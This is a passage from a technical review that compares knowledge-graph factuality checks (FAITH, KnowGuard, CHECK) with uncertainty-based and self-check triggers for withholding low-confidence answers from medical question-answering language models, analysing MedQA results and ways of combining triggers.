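How much FAITH's lead matters depends on its size. Suppose GPT-4o gets 151 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions wrong, close to its error rate in Vals AI's runs, and each trigger withholds 127 answers, or 10%. Suppose also that FAITH's withheld answers would include 51 errors (40%) and the uncertainty score's would include 38 (30%). That would be a substantial difference in ranking, but accuracy on the remaining 1,146 answers would be 91.3% with FAITH and 90.1% with uncertainty, a gap of about one point.

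Chance could produce a gap of that size. If both triggers catch the same 20 errors, FAITH alone catches another 31 and uncertainty alone another 18. Two equally good triggers would split those 49 errors at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. (These counts are invented, since the real ones would have to come from the data behind the curves.)

A lead for FAITH at every cutoff would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the results at different cutoffs are not independent. The 10% of answers withheld at one cutoff include the 5% withheld at the previous one, so a chance advantage early in the curve carries over to later points. Resampling the questions many times and redrawing both curves each time would show how often FAITH stays ahead.

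### The uncertainty score it had to beat

Zhou and colleagues compared FAITH with only one uncertainty score, and such scores vary greatly in quality. When Bentegeac and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MedQA, the probability of the answer letter predicted correctness far better than the model's stated confidence. FAITH could easily do better than stated confidence but worse than the letter's probability. To match the letter's probability, FAITH's accuracy curve would have to reach about 98% when the system withholds 28% of answers, assuming that GPT-4o did about equally well in both studies.

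The baseline's uncertainty scores may also have been too coarse for percentile cutoffs. Zhou and colleagues cite the work on Med-PaLM, which deferred questions when repeated answers disagreed, as a precedent for Reject-to-Answer. The main text doesn't specify whether their own baseline worked this way. If it did, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time to 80% of the questions, those answers would tie for the lowest uncertainty. Once the system had withheld the other 20%, it could only withhold more by picking at random, so its accuracy curve would go flat while FAITH's could keep rising. In that case, a lead for FAITH at the 50% cutoff would be weak evidence of how well the two scores separate right answers from wrong ones at the 10% cutoff, which a developer is more likely to use.

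The main text also doesn't explain what happened to answers that FAITH couldn't score. There were probably few, since a MedQA justification usually names several diseases, drugs or symptoms.

The triggers also differ in how much computation they need. FAITH needs several extra model calls and a graph search for each answer, while an uncertainty score may need nothing extra or may require the model to generate many more answers. Without knowing which uncertainty score was the baseline, a developer can't tell whether FAITH used more or less computation than the score it beat.

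FAITH also draws on UMLS, which the uncertainty score presumably did not. This doesn't matter to a developer choosing between two finished products, because access to medical knowledge is the reason to use a factuality trigger, but it limits what the comparison shows about the two kinds of signal in general. A fairer test would give GPT-4o the same graph paths that FAITH uses and then ask how confident it is. If the gap closed, FAITH's advantage would be due to UMLS rather than its formula.

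### A score for the justification and a mark for the option

FAITH scores the medical claims in GPT-4o's justification, while the accuracy curve depends only on the letter GPT-4o chose. FAITH may therefore release a wrong choice that follows a series of true claims. It may also withhold a correct choice, for example when the model picks the right drug but gets a low score for misdescribing how it works.

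The accuracy curve is arguably unfair to FAITH when a response names the right drug but gives the wrong explanation. A doctor might well prefer to withhold that answer, but the experiment counts withholding it as a loss. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence on this point, though they cover at most 48 responses.

Zhou and colleagues chose question answering because they think such tasks "purely demand a high factual accuracy on medical knowledge", whereas clinical decisions also need advanced reasoning. That description fits MMLU better than MedQA, which has many questions about diagnosis and treatment decisions. On these questions, an uncertainty score such as the probability of the answer letter has an advantage because it applies to the final choice. This makes FAITH's lead more surprising, and it has at least three possible explanations: GPT-4o's wrong choices may usually come with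 false statements, the uncertainty baseline may have been weak, or FAITH may be measuring how hard the question is.

UMLS probably records common diseases more thoroughly than rare ones, so true claims about common diseases would tend to have direct links and high scores. Models also tend to do better on common diseases. FAITH could then rank answers usefully without detecting any false claims, because it would withhold answers about obscure subjects, where GPT-4o makes more mistakes. Computing FAITH scores for correct, expert-written explanations of the same questions could test this. If low scores on those explanations also predicted GPT-4o's errors, much of the trigger's success would come from the subject of the question. Such a trigger might still be useful on MedQA, but in practice it would withhold many correct answers from patients with rare diseases.

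### When the model makes fewer mistakes

GPT-4o is an old model, and the others that Zhou and colleagues evaluated (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and the medical model OpenBioLLM) are smaller or more specialised. The best models now get about 5% of MedQA questions wrong. The table repeats the invented example for such a model, with 64 errors in 1,273 answers. The system again withholds 127 answers, and each trigger catches about the same share of the errors as before, 34% for the better trigger and 25% for the weaker one.

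| | GPT-4o, 151 errors | Stronger model, 64 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with nothing withheld | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy with the weaker trigger | 90.1% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy with the better trigger | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Errors caught, weaker and better trigger | 38 and 51 | 16 and 22 |
| Right answers withheld per error caught, better trigger | 1.5 | 4.8 |

The better trigger now adds 1.4 points of accuracy, compared with about three for GPT-4o, and its lead over the other shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.5. It also withholds nearly five right answers for every error it catches, so using it makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least nearly five times as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-4o, the threshold was 1.5 times. Withholding fewer answers would make the gain even smaller.

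MedQA is also too small to compare triggers on such a model. The better trigger catches six more errors than the weaker one. If both triggers catch the same eight errors, the better one alone catches another 14 and the weaker one alone another 8. Two equally good triggers would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 6,000 questions, nearly five times as many as the MedQA test set contains.

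Even these figures assume that triggers catch the same share of a stronger model's errors, which may be optimistic. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers less well for GPT-4.1 than for a much weaker Llama model. FAITH could have a similar problem if stronger models make fewer false statements and a larger share of their errors are bad inferences from true ones. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more for a stronger model. If the key were wrong on just 1% of the questions, as many as 13 of the 64 apparent errors could be right answers that no trigger should catch.

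So the size of FAITH's advantage almost certainly doesn't carry over to current models on MedQA. FAITH might still have some advantage, but the experiment gives little reason to be confident of that. A trigger has more room to help on harder tasks. The fourteen models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested got about half of the medical questions wrong when they had to answer without options, and repeating Zhou and colleagues' experiment in that format would be far more informative than running the multiple-choice version again.

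*Rethinking LLM Verification* tested newer models on a different medical task. GPT-5.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had to verify hypotheses based on multiple-choice questions from MedQA and a second medical set, MedReason, and could abstain. Only the cases where a model abstained were then checked against a medical ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts and their relations. Question-level accuracy rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. If the starting figure counts abstentions as errors, some of the remaining 17% were abstentions rather than wrong answers. The method doesn't compare the two kinds of trigger, because it uses the model's uncertainty to select cases and then the ontology to help settle them. But the size of the gain suggests that outside knowledge can still help a recent model when it is unsure.

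### A medical comparison with a different kind of abstention

*KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also compared a knowledge graph with a model's own confidence on medical cases, but there abstaining means asking the patient another question. The model plays a doctor who starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In each round it either gives a diagnosis or asks another question. A second model plays the patient and reveals the relevant facts when asked.

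KnowGuard's graph contains about 22,000 medical concepts and more than 100,000 relations from over 300 World Health Organization guidelines. After each reply from the patient, KnowGuard retrieves facts by searching the graph for the new information and by following links from concepts that came up earlier. It then ranks the facts by similarity to the reply, by the model's own rating of their relevance, and by how often their concepts have already appeared, with extra weight for facts about the patient's population group. GPT-4 uses the top-ranked facts to decide whether to diagnose or to keep asking questions.

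Dang and colleagues tested this on 3,061 cases from three medical question sets, including MedQA. The other methods relied on GPT-4's judgment of its own confidence, except for one that gave it long retrieved documents. The table shows the results on the MedQA cases, first with plain prompts and then with GPT-4 both writing out its reasons and making each decision several times to find the most consistent one.

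| Method | Accuracy, plain | Rounds, plain | Accuracy, with additions | Rounds, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decision to abstain | 66.0% | 7.7 | 72.9% | 13.0 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 | 61.7% | 2.5 | 64.2% | 4.6 |
| Confidence on a described scale | 64.2% | 5.2 | 65.5% | 6.3 |
| Long documents | 60.0% | 3.2 | 59.4% | 3.3 |
| KnowGuard | 71.0% | 5.4 | 74.1% | 5.4 |

KnowGuard had the highest accuracy in both versions. With the additions, it led the yes-or-no decision by only 1.2 points, which is within the spread Dang and colleagues report for these figures, but it needed fewer than half as many rounds, sparing a patient seven or eight questions. The poor results with long documents also show that access to outside knowledge isn't enough by itself.

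It is less clear that the graph improved the decision to abstain. GPT-4 is given the retrieved facts both when it diagnoses and when it decides whether to ask more questions, so the facts could raise accuracy without affecting when it stops. Dang and colleagues' tests of the separate components suggest that this happened. On the MedQA cases, adding graph facts to retrieved text raised accuracy from 64.8% to 70.7%, while the average number of rounds stayed at about 3.2. On cases from CRAFT-MD, another of the three sets, it raised accuracy by six points with no change in the number of rounds. On the third set, AfriMed-QA, it hardly changed accuracy but reduced the average by about half a round. GPT-4 might have distributed its questions better among the patients without changing the average, but the simpler explanation for the first two sets is that the facts helped it reach the right diagnosis.

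Zhou and colleagues' experiment avoids this confusion and isolates the trigger, because withholding an answer can't change what the answer is. KnowGuard doesn't isolate the trigger, but it comes closer to a real consultation, where a doctor who isn't sure usually asks another question.

### Asking the same model to check its answer

An uncertainty trigger can also include a check, in which a developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. This resembles a factuality check but uses no outside source, so it helps to separate the value of rechecking an answer from the value of medical knowledge. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared this kind of self-check with simpler confidence scores on two non-medical question sets, ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

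Phalod computed two confidence scores from the log-probabilities that five small open models gave to the words of each answer option. One score was the average per token and the other was the total. For the self-check, each model judged the option with the highest average as "True" or "False", and the score was the probability it gave to "True". The table shows the AUROC for three of the models.

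| Question set and model | Average per token | Total | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the self-check beat the per-token average on both sets. Phalod resampled the questions to get 95% intervals for the lead, and both were entirely above zero (0.29 to 0.37 on ARC-Challenge and 0.02 to 0.13 on TruthfulQA). Someone who compared the self-check only with that average could have concluded that it works better than confidence scores. However, the self-check beat the total on ARC-Challenge but lost to it on TruthfulQA. For the DeepSeek model, which is about the same size as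 Qwen2.5-7B, the self-check lost to both scores on both sets.

The wording of the check also mattered. On TruthfulQA, rephrasing it as an audit raised a smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62, slightly above that of the per-token average, which had outperformed the original wording.

A higher AUROC didn't always mean fewer errors among the released answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the self-check had a higher AUROC than the total, but when the model released 80% of its answers, 27.1% of those were wrong with the self-check and 23.5% with the total. The two scores ranked different answers because the total was also used to select an option for each question, and the options selected this way were presumably right more often.

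These results come from small models on general questions, so they don't show which trigger would perform better on MedQA. But they show that the better trigger can easily change with the baseline, the model and the question set, and Zhou and colleagues' main text describes only one baseline curve, for one model on one question set.

### Asking a second model to challenge the answer

Sedoc and colleagues used a second model as the checker. The first model, the prover, picks an option and supports it with three to five short claims. The second, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim and wait for a defence. The system releases an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed its choice. Like the self-check, this method uses no outside source, but the verifier can detect a step that doesn't follow, which FAITH's search for links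 between concepts would miss.

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. It isn't a medical test, and only 19 of the questions are about biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. For comparison, Sonnet answered each question eight times, and the system released the answer only if all eight answers agreed.

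| Rule for releasing an answer | Model calls per question | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% |
| Verifier accepts after at least one challenge | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% |
| All eight answers agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% |

Sedoc and colleagues' results for eight samples don't support their claim that an argument's ability to survive a challenge is a better sign of correctness than agreement between samples. Requiring all eight samples to agree released 130 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while the basic verifier rule released 128 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The stricter verifier rule had lower coverage and lower accuracy than agreement. Part of the difference comes from better answers, because taking the most common of eight answers raised Sonnet's overall accuracy to 83.3%, compared with 76.8% under the basic verifier rule. The verifier's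 clearest advantage is that the basic rule needs fewer than half as many calls.

This is the opposite of the result on MedQA, where the check beat the uncertainty score. The two results don't contradict each other, because a language model acting as verifier and a search through UMLS are very different checks. But the difference is a reason to include a strong sampling baseline, such as agreement among eight answers, in any future test of FAITH.

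The closest their paper comes to a medical result is on 147 biology and medicine questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the system released 46% of its answers to these questions. Half of the released answers were wrong, compared with 67% of the withheld ones. The verifier separated right from wrong answers much better in mathematics, where the error rates were 23% for released answers and 72% for withheld ones. Sedoc and colleagues distinguish faulty reasoning, which a verifier can detect without much knowledge of the subject, from false beliefs about facts, which it can detect only if it has the factual knowledge itself. If that is right, it may help explain the weaker result in medicine, where many questions depend on facts.

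A weak verifier can be worse than having no verifier. Over all subjects on that exam, 15% of the answers released by Sonnet with Haiku as its verifier were right, compared with 22% of those withheld, so releasing answers at random would have been better. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess.

On GPQA Diamond, the stricter verifier rule and the agreement rule often released different answers. The verifier rule withheld 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed, and the samples disagreed on 9 of the 13 wrong answers that the verifier rule released. Requiring both signals left 107 answers, of which 103 were right. Compared with agreement alone, this withheld 8 more wrong answers but also 27 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a right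 answer does good.

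## Errors that one trigger catches and the other misses

On GPQA Diamond, the verifier and the repeated samples often caught different errors. A factuality score and an uncertainty score have even less in common than those two methods. An uncertainty score can catch a wrong answer mainly when the model answers differently if asked again, while a factuality score can catch one mainly when the model's claims don't match the source.

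| | Claims conflict with the source or lack support | Claims match the source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary | The model names a different wrong enzyme each time it explains Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disease. Either trigger can catch this. | The model wavers between a heart attack and a clot in the lung, and gives only true facts about each. Only the uncertainty trigger can catch this. |
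| Answers repeat | The model always states that codeine is contraindicated in deep vein thrombosis. Only the factuality trigger can catch this. | The model always blames pneumococcus for a pneumonia that began in hospital, and gives only true facts about pneumococcus. Both triggers are likely to miss this. |

The codeine error comes from *Fact or Guesswork* (2025), in which Li, Wang and colleagues turned relations from UMLS into true-or-false statements. GPT-4o-mini accepted the false statement about codeine, though they didn't test whether it would do so every time.

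In a pneumonia case from the tests by Wang, Wang and Yang, a patient who had spent a week in hospital after a stroke developed a fever, a cough with pus and a new shadow on the lung. All eight of the model's answers were *Streptococcus pneumoniae* (pneumococcus), a leading cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The correct answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*. UMLS almost certainly links pneumococcus to pneumonia, so FAITH would probably have given the justification a high score.

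### Unanimous wrong answers

Wang, Wang and Yang designed ProbeGuard for unanimous answers, which a score based on disagreement can't rank. It runs on top of an existing system that samples eight answers to each question. If the answers disagree, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and samples eight more, until all eight agree or it reaches eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B, all eight agreed in the first round on 746 MedQA questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong.

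Unanimous answers are wrong more often on harder questions. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the first eight answers agreed 29% of the time, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A stronger model makes this error less often. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers.

ProbeGuard's process score combines 34 features of how the answers came to agree, such as how many rounds a minority answer lasted. The error rate rose from 13.4% when the answers agreed at once to 58.2% when they took four rounds to agree. Over all MedQA questions, the process score had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.512 for agreement in the final round.

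That comparison makes the process score look better than it is, because the system stops when all eight answers agree, so final agreement is the same for almost every question. The entropy of the first eight answers, the multiple-choice form of semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.681. Without the features that compare the written justifications, the process score fell to 0.682, so the vote history seems to add almost nothing beyond the first round.

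When the first round is unanimous, there is no history to examine, so ProbeGuard relies on two other signals. The one that takes less compute measures whether the concluding sentences of the eight justifications imply one another. Wang, Wang and Yang expected the justifications for a shared wrong answer to differ, because there is no true mechanism for all eight to cite. The signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.587 on the unanimous MedQA answers.

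One explanation may be that models often give different reasons for the same answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical decisions. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers on average, but the medical concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. The more consistently a model repeated an answer, the lower its reasoning tended to score for faithfulness (a rank correlation of −0.47). The agreement and overlap figures come from comparing different models, whereas ProbeGuard compares justifications from the same model, but they suggest that differing reasons are poor evidence of an error.

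The other signal, the counter-evidence probe, is more useful. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against its own answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers the question eight more times using the documents, with instructions to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The keep rate is the share of new answers that match the original. In the pneumonia case, one query was about common pathogens in hospital-acquired pneumonia after a stroke, and the model switched to *Staphylococcus aureus* in all eight new answers. On another question, about how an antibody protects mucous membranes, the original answer was right and the model kept it all eight times.

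Across three question sets, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong majority answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The content of the documents seems to cause this difference. With the sceptical instruction but no documents, no majority answer changed on the 746 MedQA questions. With irrelevant documents, 1.0% of the wrong answers changed. With the counter-evidence and a neutral instruction, 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones changed.

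The probe still misses most unanimous errors. On MedQA, the majority answer changed for 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. Withholding those 41 answers would lower the error rate on the rest only from 13.4% to 12.2%.

The keep rate is more informative than a change of majority, with an AUROC of 0.642. Combining it with the comparison of justifications raises this to 0.685. The average log-probability of the original replies, which needs no search, reached 0.680 on the same questions, and all three signals together reached 0.730. However, the average log-probability did worse than guessing over all MedQA questions, so a developer would have to use it only on the unanimous ones.

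Wang, Wang and Yang then set a threshold with Learn-then-Test, aiming for an error rate of at most 15%. Using the keep rate and the comparison of justifications, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. About 19% of the withheld answers must have been wrong, so the rule withheld more than four right answers for every wrong one.

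Much of that loss comes from having too few calibration questions, because the error rate on the unanimous answers was already below 15% before the system withheld any. With more calibration questions, the system gave 89% of the unanimous answers. It could then also meet a 10% error target, but only by withholding all but 22% of them.

Emergency medicine was an exception. Of its 42 unanimous answers, 26% were wrong, and 19% of its released answers were wrong, which is above the target error rate. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers the average over all specialties, but a hospital would want a stricter threshold for emergency medicine. Probing a question takes a median of 114 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for the original answers. All three models tested were small, and every question was multiple choice.

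### Confident errors outside medicine

A model sometimes makes confident errors on questions it can answer correctly. For *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly every time when asked plainly. When they added an innocuous introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, the model got some of the questions wrong. Between 10% and 40% of those errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This held whether certainty was measured by token probabilities or by semantic entropy.

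Changing the wording of a prompt might reveal these errors, though sampling the same prompt again wouldn't. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that models made under two different prompt introductions. For their Llama and Mistral models, only 7% to 35% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both. A medical system could therefore ask the model a question in several wordings and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of doubt. This wouldn't catch a misconception that the model repeats in every wording.

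*From Tokens to Semantics*, a 2026 paper by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, measured how often semantic entropy fails completely. They usually sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. If all the answers fell into one group, semantic entropy was zero. Among the questions that models got wrong, the share with zero entropy ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

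The 99% probably overstates how often the models repeated the same mistake. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers if their embeddings were similar enough, and long summaries of the same text can have very similar embeddings even if they give different figures. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on the summaries, while a measure that used the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups reached 0.75. But with GPT-4.1-mini, that measure did no better than guessing.

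Token probabilities can still indicate some uncertainty when all the answers have the same meaning. In these single-group cases, an uncertainty score based on token probabilities was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of Pawar and colleagues' seven question sets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers had lower uncertainty scores than the median right answer. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. On questions where all the answers had one meaning, its score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. This is better than semantic entropy, which can only score 0.50 on such questions, but still too low to find stable mistakes reliably.

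A model's internal activations may contain more information about whether an answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on these activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 and far outperformed semantic entropy. On ordinary questions, the two methods did about equally well. A classifier trained on one question set performed close to chance on others, though training on several sets together largely fixed this. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the paper tested it on supplied answers, which may be easier to classify than the model's own.

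High consistency could also be a warning sign when a hospital chooses a model. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply medical concepts across related prompts. After adjusting for MedQA scores, more consistent models were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. But within one model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes occurred, so the finding can't be used to set a threshold.

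### True claims that support a wrong answer

Factuality scores miss different errors. The pneumonia justification contained sound statements but left out the week in hospital, and checking statements one by one can't reveal an omission. Factuality scores also miss facts that are true in general but don't suit the patient. For example, a knowledge graph will support the claim that trimethoprim treats urinary infections, but doctors generally avoid the drug in early pregnancy.

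FAITH's search for the shortest path adds to this problem. Exam writers choose plausible wrong options, which tend to be close to the patient's symptoms in a medical graph. For example, *Staphylococcus aureus* and pneumococcus both cause pneumonia, so a direct link supports either answer. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, found that longer paths from the question to the answer helped Qwen3.5 models more than shorter ones did. They suggest that the extra steps help a model distinguish an answer with a real chain of evidence from one that is only nearby in the graph. The models used the paths while answering questions, whereas FAITH checks answers, so the study didn't directly test FAITH, but it is a reason to test longer paths in a checker.

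An uncertainty score can still catch some of these errors, for example if the model hesitates between the two bacteria.

A factuality checker that relies on outdated sources can pass wrong answers and reject correct ones. Doctors used to recommend daily low-dose aspirin to many healthy older people to prevent a first heart attack. Since 2022, an influential US panel has advised against starting it for this purpose at 60 or over. A checker that uses an older textbook would pass the old advice and reject the new. The model's uncertainty score may be high if its training text contains both versions, but the model may have learned only the old one, in which case neither trigger would stop the answer.

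### Right answers that the source can't support

Gaps in a knowledge graph cause a factuality trigger to withhold correct answers that an uncertainty trigger would release. FAITH leaves out claims with concepts it can't match to the graph, so these errors come mainly from concepts it matches wrongly and from true relations missing from the graph.

Zeng and colleagues checked all 219 links to UMLS concepts that two common tools, MetaMap and scispaCy, produced for 40 MedQA answer options. They found that 36% of MetaMap's links and 47% of scispaCy's were correct. The rest were wrong or too general to be useful. MetaMap did find at least one correct concept for every option, so the difficulty is choosing among its links. FAITH matches concepts through the UMLS programming interface, which may be more or less accurate than these tools.

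The tool and vocabulary also determine how much of the graph a system can reach. In the published files of QA-GNN, an older system that answers questions with a UMLS-based graph, 58.8% of MedQA answer options had no matching concept. With MetaMap, about 1% had none. Some systems keep only two of the vocabularies in UMLS, which removes more than 98% of the matched concepts. When Zeng and colleagues replaced one UMLS release with the next, the matched concepts changed for at least 99.4% of MedQA questions.

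Zeng and colleagues also retrained QA-GNN with an almost empty graph. It got 37.4% of MedQA questions right, compared with 37.5% to 38.7% with various versions of UMLS. A second system lost accuracy without the graph. Both are small, old models that use the graph to choose an answer, so the results are weak evidence about using a graph to check a finished answer. But the QA-GNN result shows that a system can include UMLS without benefiting from it, so a developer should test a factuality trigger by scrambling its graph and seeing whether the trigger gets worse.

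Using a language model as the checker avoids the matching problem, but the checker may share the answering model's mistakes. Li and colleagues tested models on 3,000 true-or-false statements from UMLS without giving them a source. On average, three GPT models from 2024 or earlier accepted 69% of the true statements and rejected 88% of the false ones. A checker that relied on the same knowledge would reject nearly a third of true claims. Accuracy was lower for rare conditions, so patients with those conditions would lose correct answers most often. Giving the models relevant facts from UMLS improved their accuracy considerably.

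A checker that has a source still isn't independent if the same model wrote the source. CHECK, a system for detecting medical hallucinations, has this weakness. In *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to summarise clinical trials, answer questions about them and judge the answers against the summaries. The judge labelled 31% of the answers as hallucinations when the model had seen only a trial's title, and 0.3% when it had seen the summary. The 0.3% figure mainly shows that the model's answers agreed with the summary it was given. If the model had misread the trial record when summarising it, its answers could repeat the mistake and the judge could miss it. Human reviewers checked some of the summaries and verdicts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

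### Combining the triggers at equal coverage

The simplest ways to combine the triggers are to withhold an answer if either fires, or only if both do. If each trigger alone withholds 10% of answers, the "either" rule withholds between 10% and 20%, and the "both" rule withholds at most 10%. To compare the rules at equal coverage, the developer needs to set the cutoffs so that each trigger fires less often under the "either" rule than under the "both" rule.

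Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 150 wrong. Each trigger gives a strong alarm, a mild alarm or none. The numbers below are invented and compare an incomplete knowledge graph with a more complete one.

| Alarms | Answers | Wrong, patchy graph | Wrong, fuller graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| One strong, one mild | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Strong uncertainty alarm only | 30 | 15 | 15 |
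| Strong factuality alarm only | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Both mild | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| All others | 840 | 76 | 64 |

The "either" rule withholds every answer with at least one strong alarm, and the "both" rule withholds every answer with two alarms of any strength. A fitted combination uses marked answers to estimate the error rate in each row, then withholds answers from the rows with the highest estimated rates first. Each rule withholds 100 answers.

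| Rule | Errors caught, patchy graph | Selective accuracy | Errors caught, fuller graph | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 50 | 88.9% | 62 | 90.2% |
| Both | 53 | 89.2% | 53 | 89.2% |
| Fitted | 56 | 89.6% | 62 | 90.2% |

With the patchy graph, 24 of the 30 answers with a strong alarm from the factuality score alone are correct, and the "either" rule withholds all 30. The "both" rule releases all 30 because their uncertainty scores are low, including the six that are wrong. With the fuller graph, most answers in that row are wrong despite low uncertainty, so "either" becomes the better rule. The fitted combination does at least as well as the other rules in both cases because the fitting adjusts how much each score counts. No rule can do much about the errors in the last row, where neither score gives a clear warning.

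A fitted combination of scores needs enough marked answers to the kind of questions it will be used on. Pawar and colleagues fitted several combinations of semantic entropy and token probabilities, usually on fewer than 200 answers. One type was the best method in nearly half of their comparisons. Another had an AUROC of 0.41 on the financial summaries with GPT-5.4, worse than both guessing and semantic entropy alone.

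### Tests of combined triggers

The broadest comparison of outside checks and internal signals, *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025), uses general-knowledge questions. It applied both to the same answers from two open models on six question sets. Thirteen internal methods used the model's outputs or activations, and four outside checks compared the answers with Wikipedia. The best internal method beat the best outside check in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

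When a method of one kind misjudged an answer, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind. Su and colleagues conclude that the two kinds complement each other. A method that is right about 63% of the time overall would achieve the same figure if the errors were unrelated, so the result doesn't mean that either kind is especially good at catching the other's errors. Combining the two is still worthwhile even if their errors are only unrelated.

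Su and colleagues tried five combinations, and at least one of them beat the best single method in ten of the twelve cases. But a developer has to choose a combination in advance, and none of the five was best throughout. Their two-stage pipeline beat the best single method in seven cases. In one of the others, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, while the best single method reached 0.72. Their claim that combinations consistently outperform every individual method is therefore too strong. Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly, with AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.55, so the results may understate what a good uncertainty score would contribute.

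There is less evidence from medicine. Zhou and colleagues suggest using FAITH alongside other ways of detecting hallucinations, but their Reject-to-Answer experiment used each trigger separately. ProbeGuard comes closer to testing a combination in medicine, because its keep rate depends on retrieved documents while log-probability depends only on the model. Adding log-probability improved its results, which supports combining an outside check with an internal signal on the questions where disagreement between answers doesn't help.

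CHECK combines the two kinds of trigger. A judge looks for support and contradiction in a database, while a classifier estimates the chance of a hallucination from the token probabilities of several models. CHECK accepts an answer if both find it factual and flags it if both find a hallucination. If they disagree, or if the database neither supports nor contradicts the answer, CHECK refers it to a person. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues interpret an answer flagged only by the database check as a false fact the model learned in training, and one flagged only by the classifier as a possible logical error. An outdated database or a misreading by the judge could produce the same disagreements.

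Checking against the database left 2% to 29% of answers undecided, depending on how much information the model had received. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had people review 20 of these answers, the ten that the classifier rated most likely to be hallucinations and the ten it rated least likely. The classifier was right on 19 of the 20. Many of the low-risk answers were true statements that the judge had failed to recognise in the database, so the classifier could have prevented some wrong refusals. But the review covered only the extremes, and the answers in between are presumably harder to classify.

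The classifier also learned from the database judge's labels, so it may have picked up some of the judge's mistakes. On MedQA, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues used the classifier without the database. GPT-4o's accuracy was above 96% on the 30% of answers with the lowest estimated risk and between 70% and 87% on the 40% with the highest. The ranking is useful, but it comes from an uncertainty trigger alone, and the researchers did not compare the full combination with each of its two parts at equal coverage.

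## What to do with an answer that scores too low

Most of the accuracy figures so far assume that the system withholds a low-scoring answer and shows nothing in its place. This is simple to build, but often half or more of the withheld answers are right. A developer can instead have the system look up evidence and answer again, delete only the doubtful claims, ask the user for missing facts, or pass the question to a clinician. These alternatives can keep some of the right answers, but they take more computation or more of people's time, and some let wrong answers reach the user.

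### Retrieving evidence and answering again

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches an outside source and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. Many systems do this for every question, but a system with a trigger can reserve it for answers that score too low.

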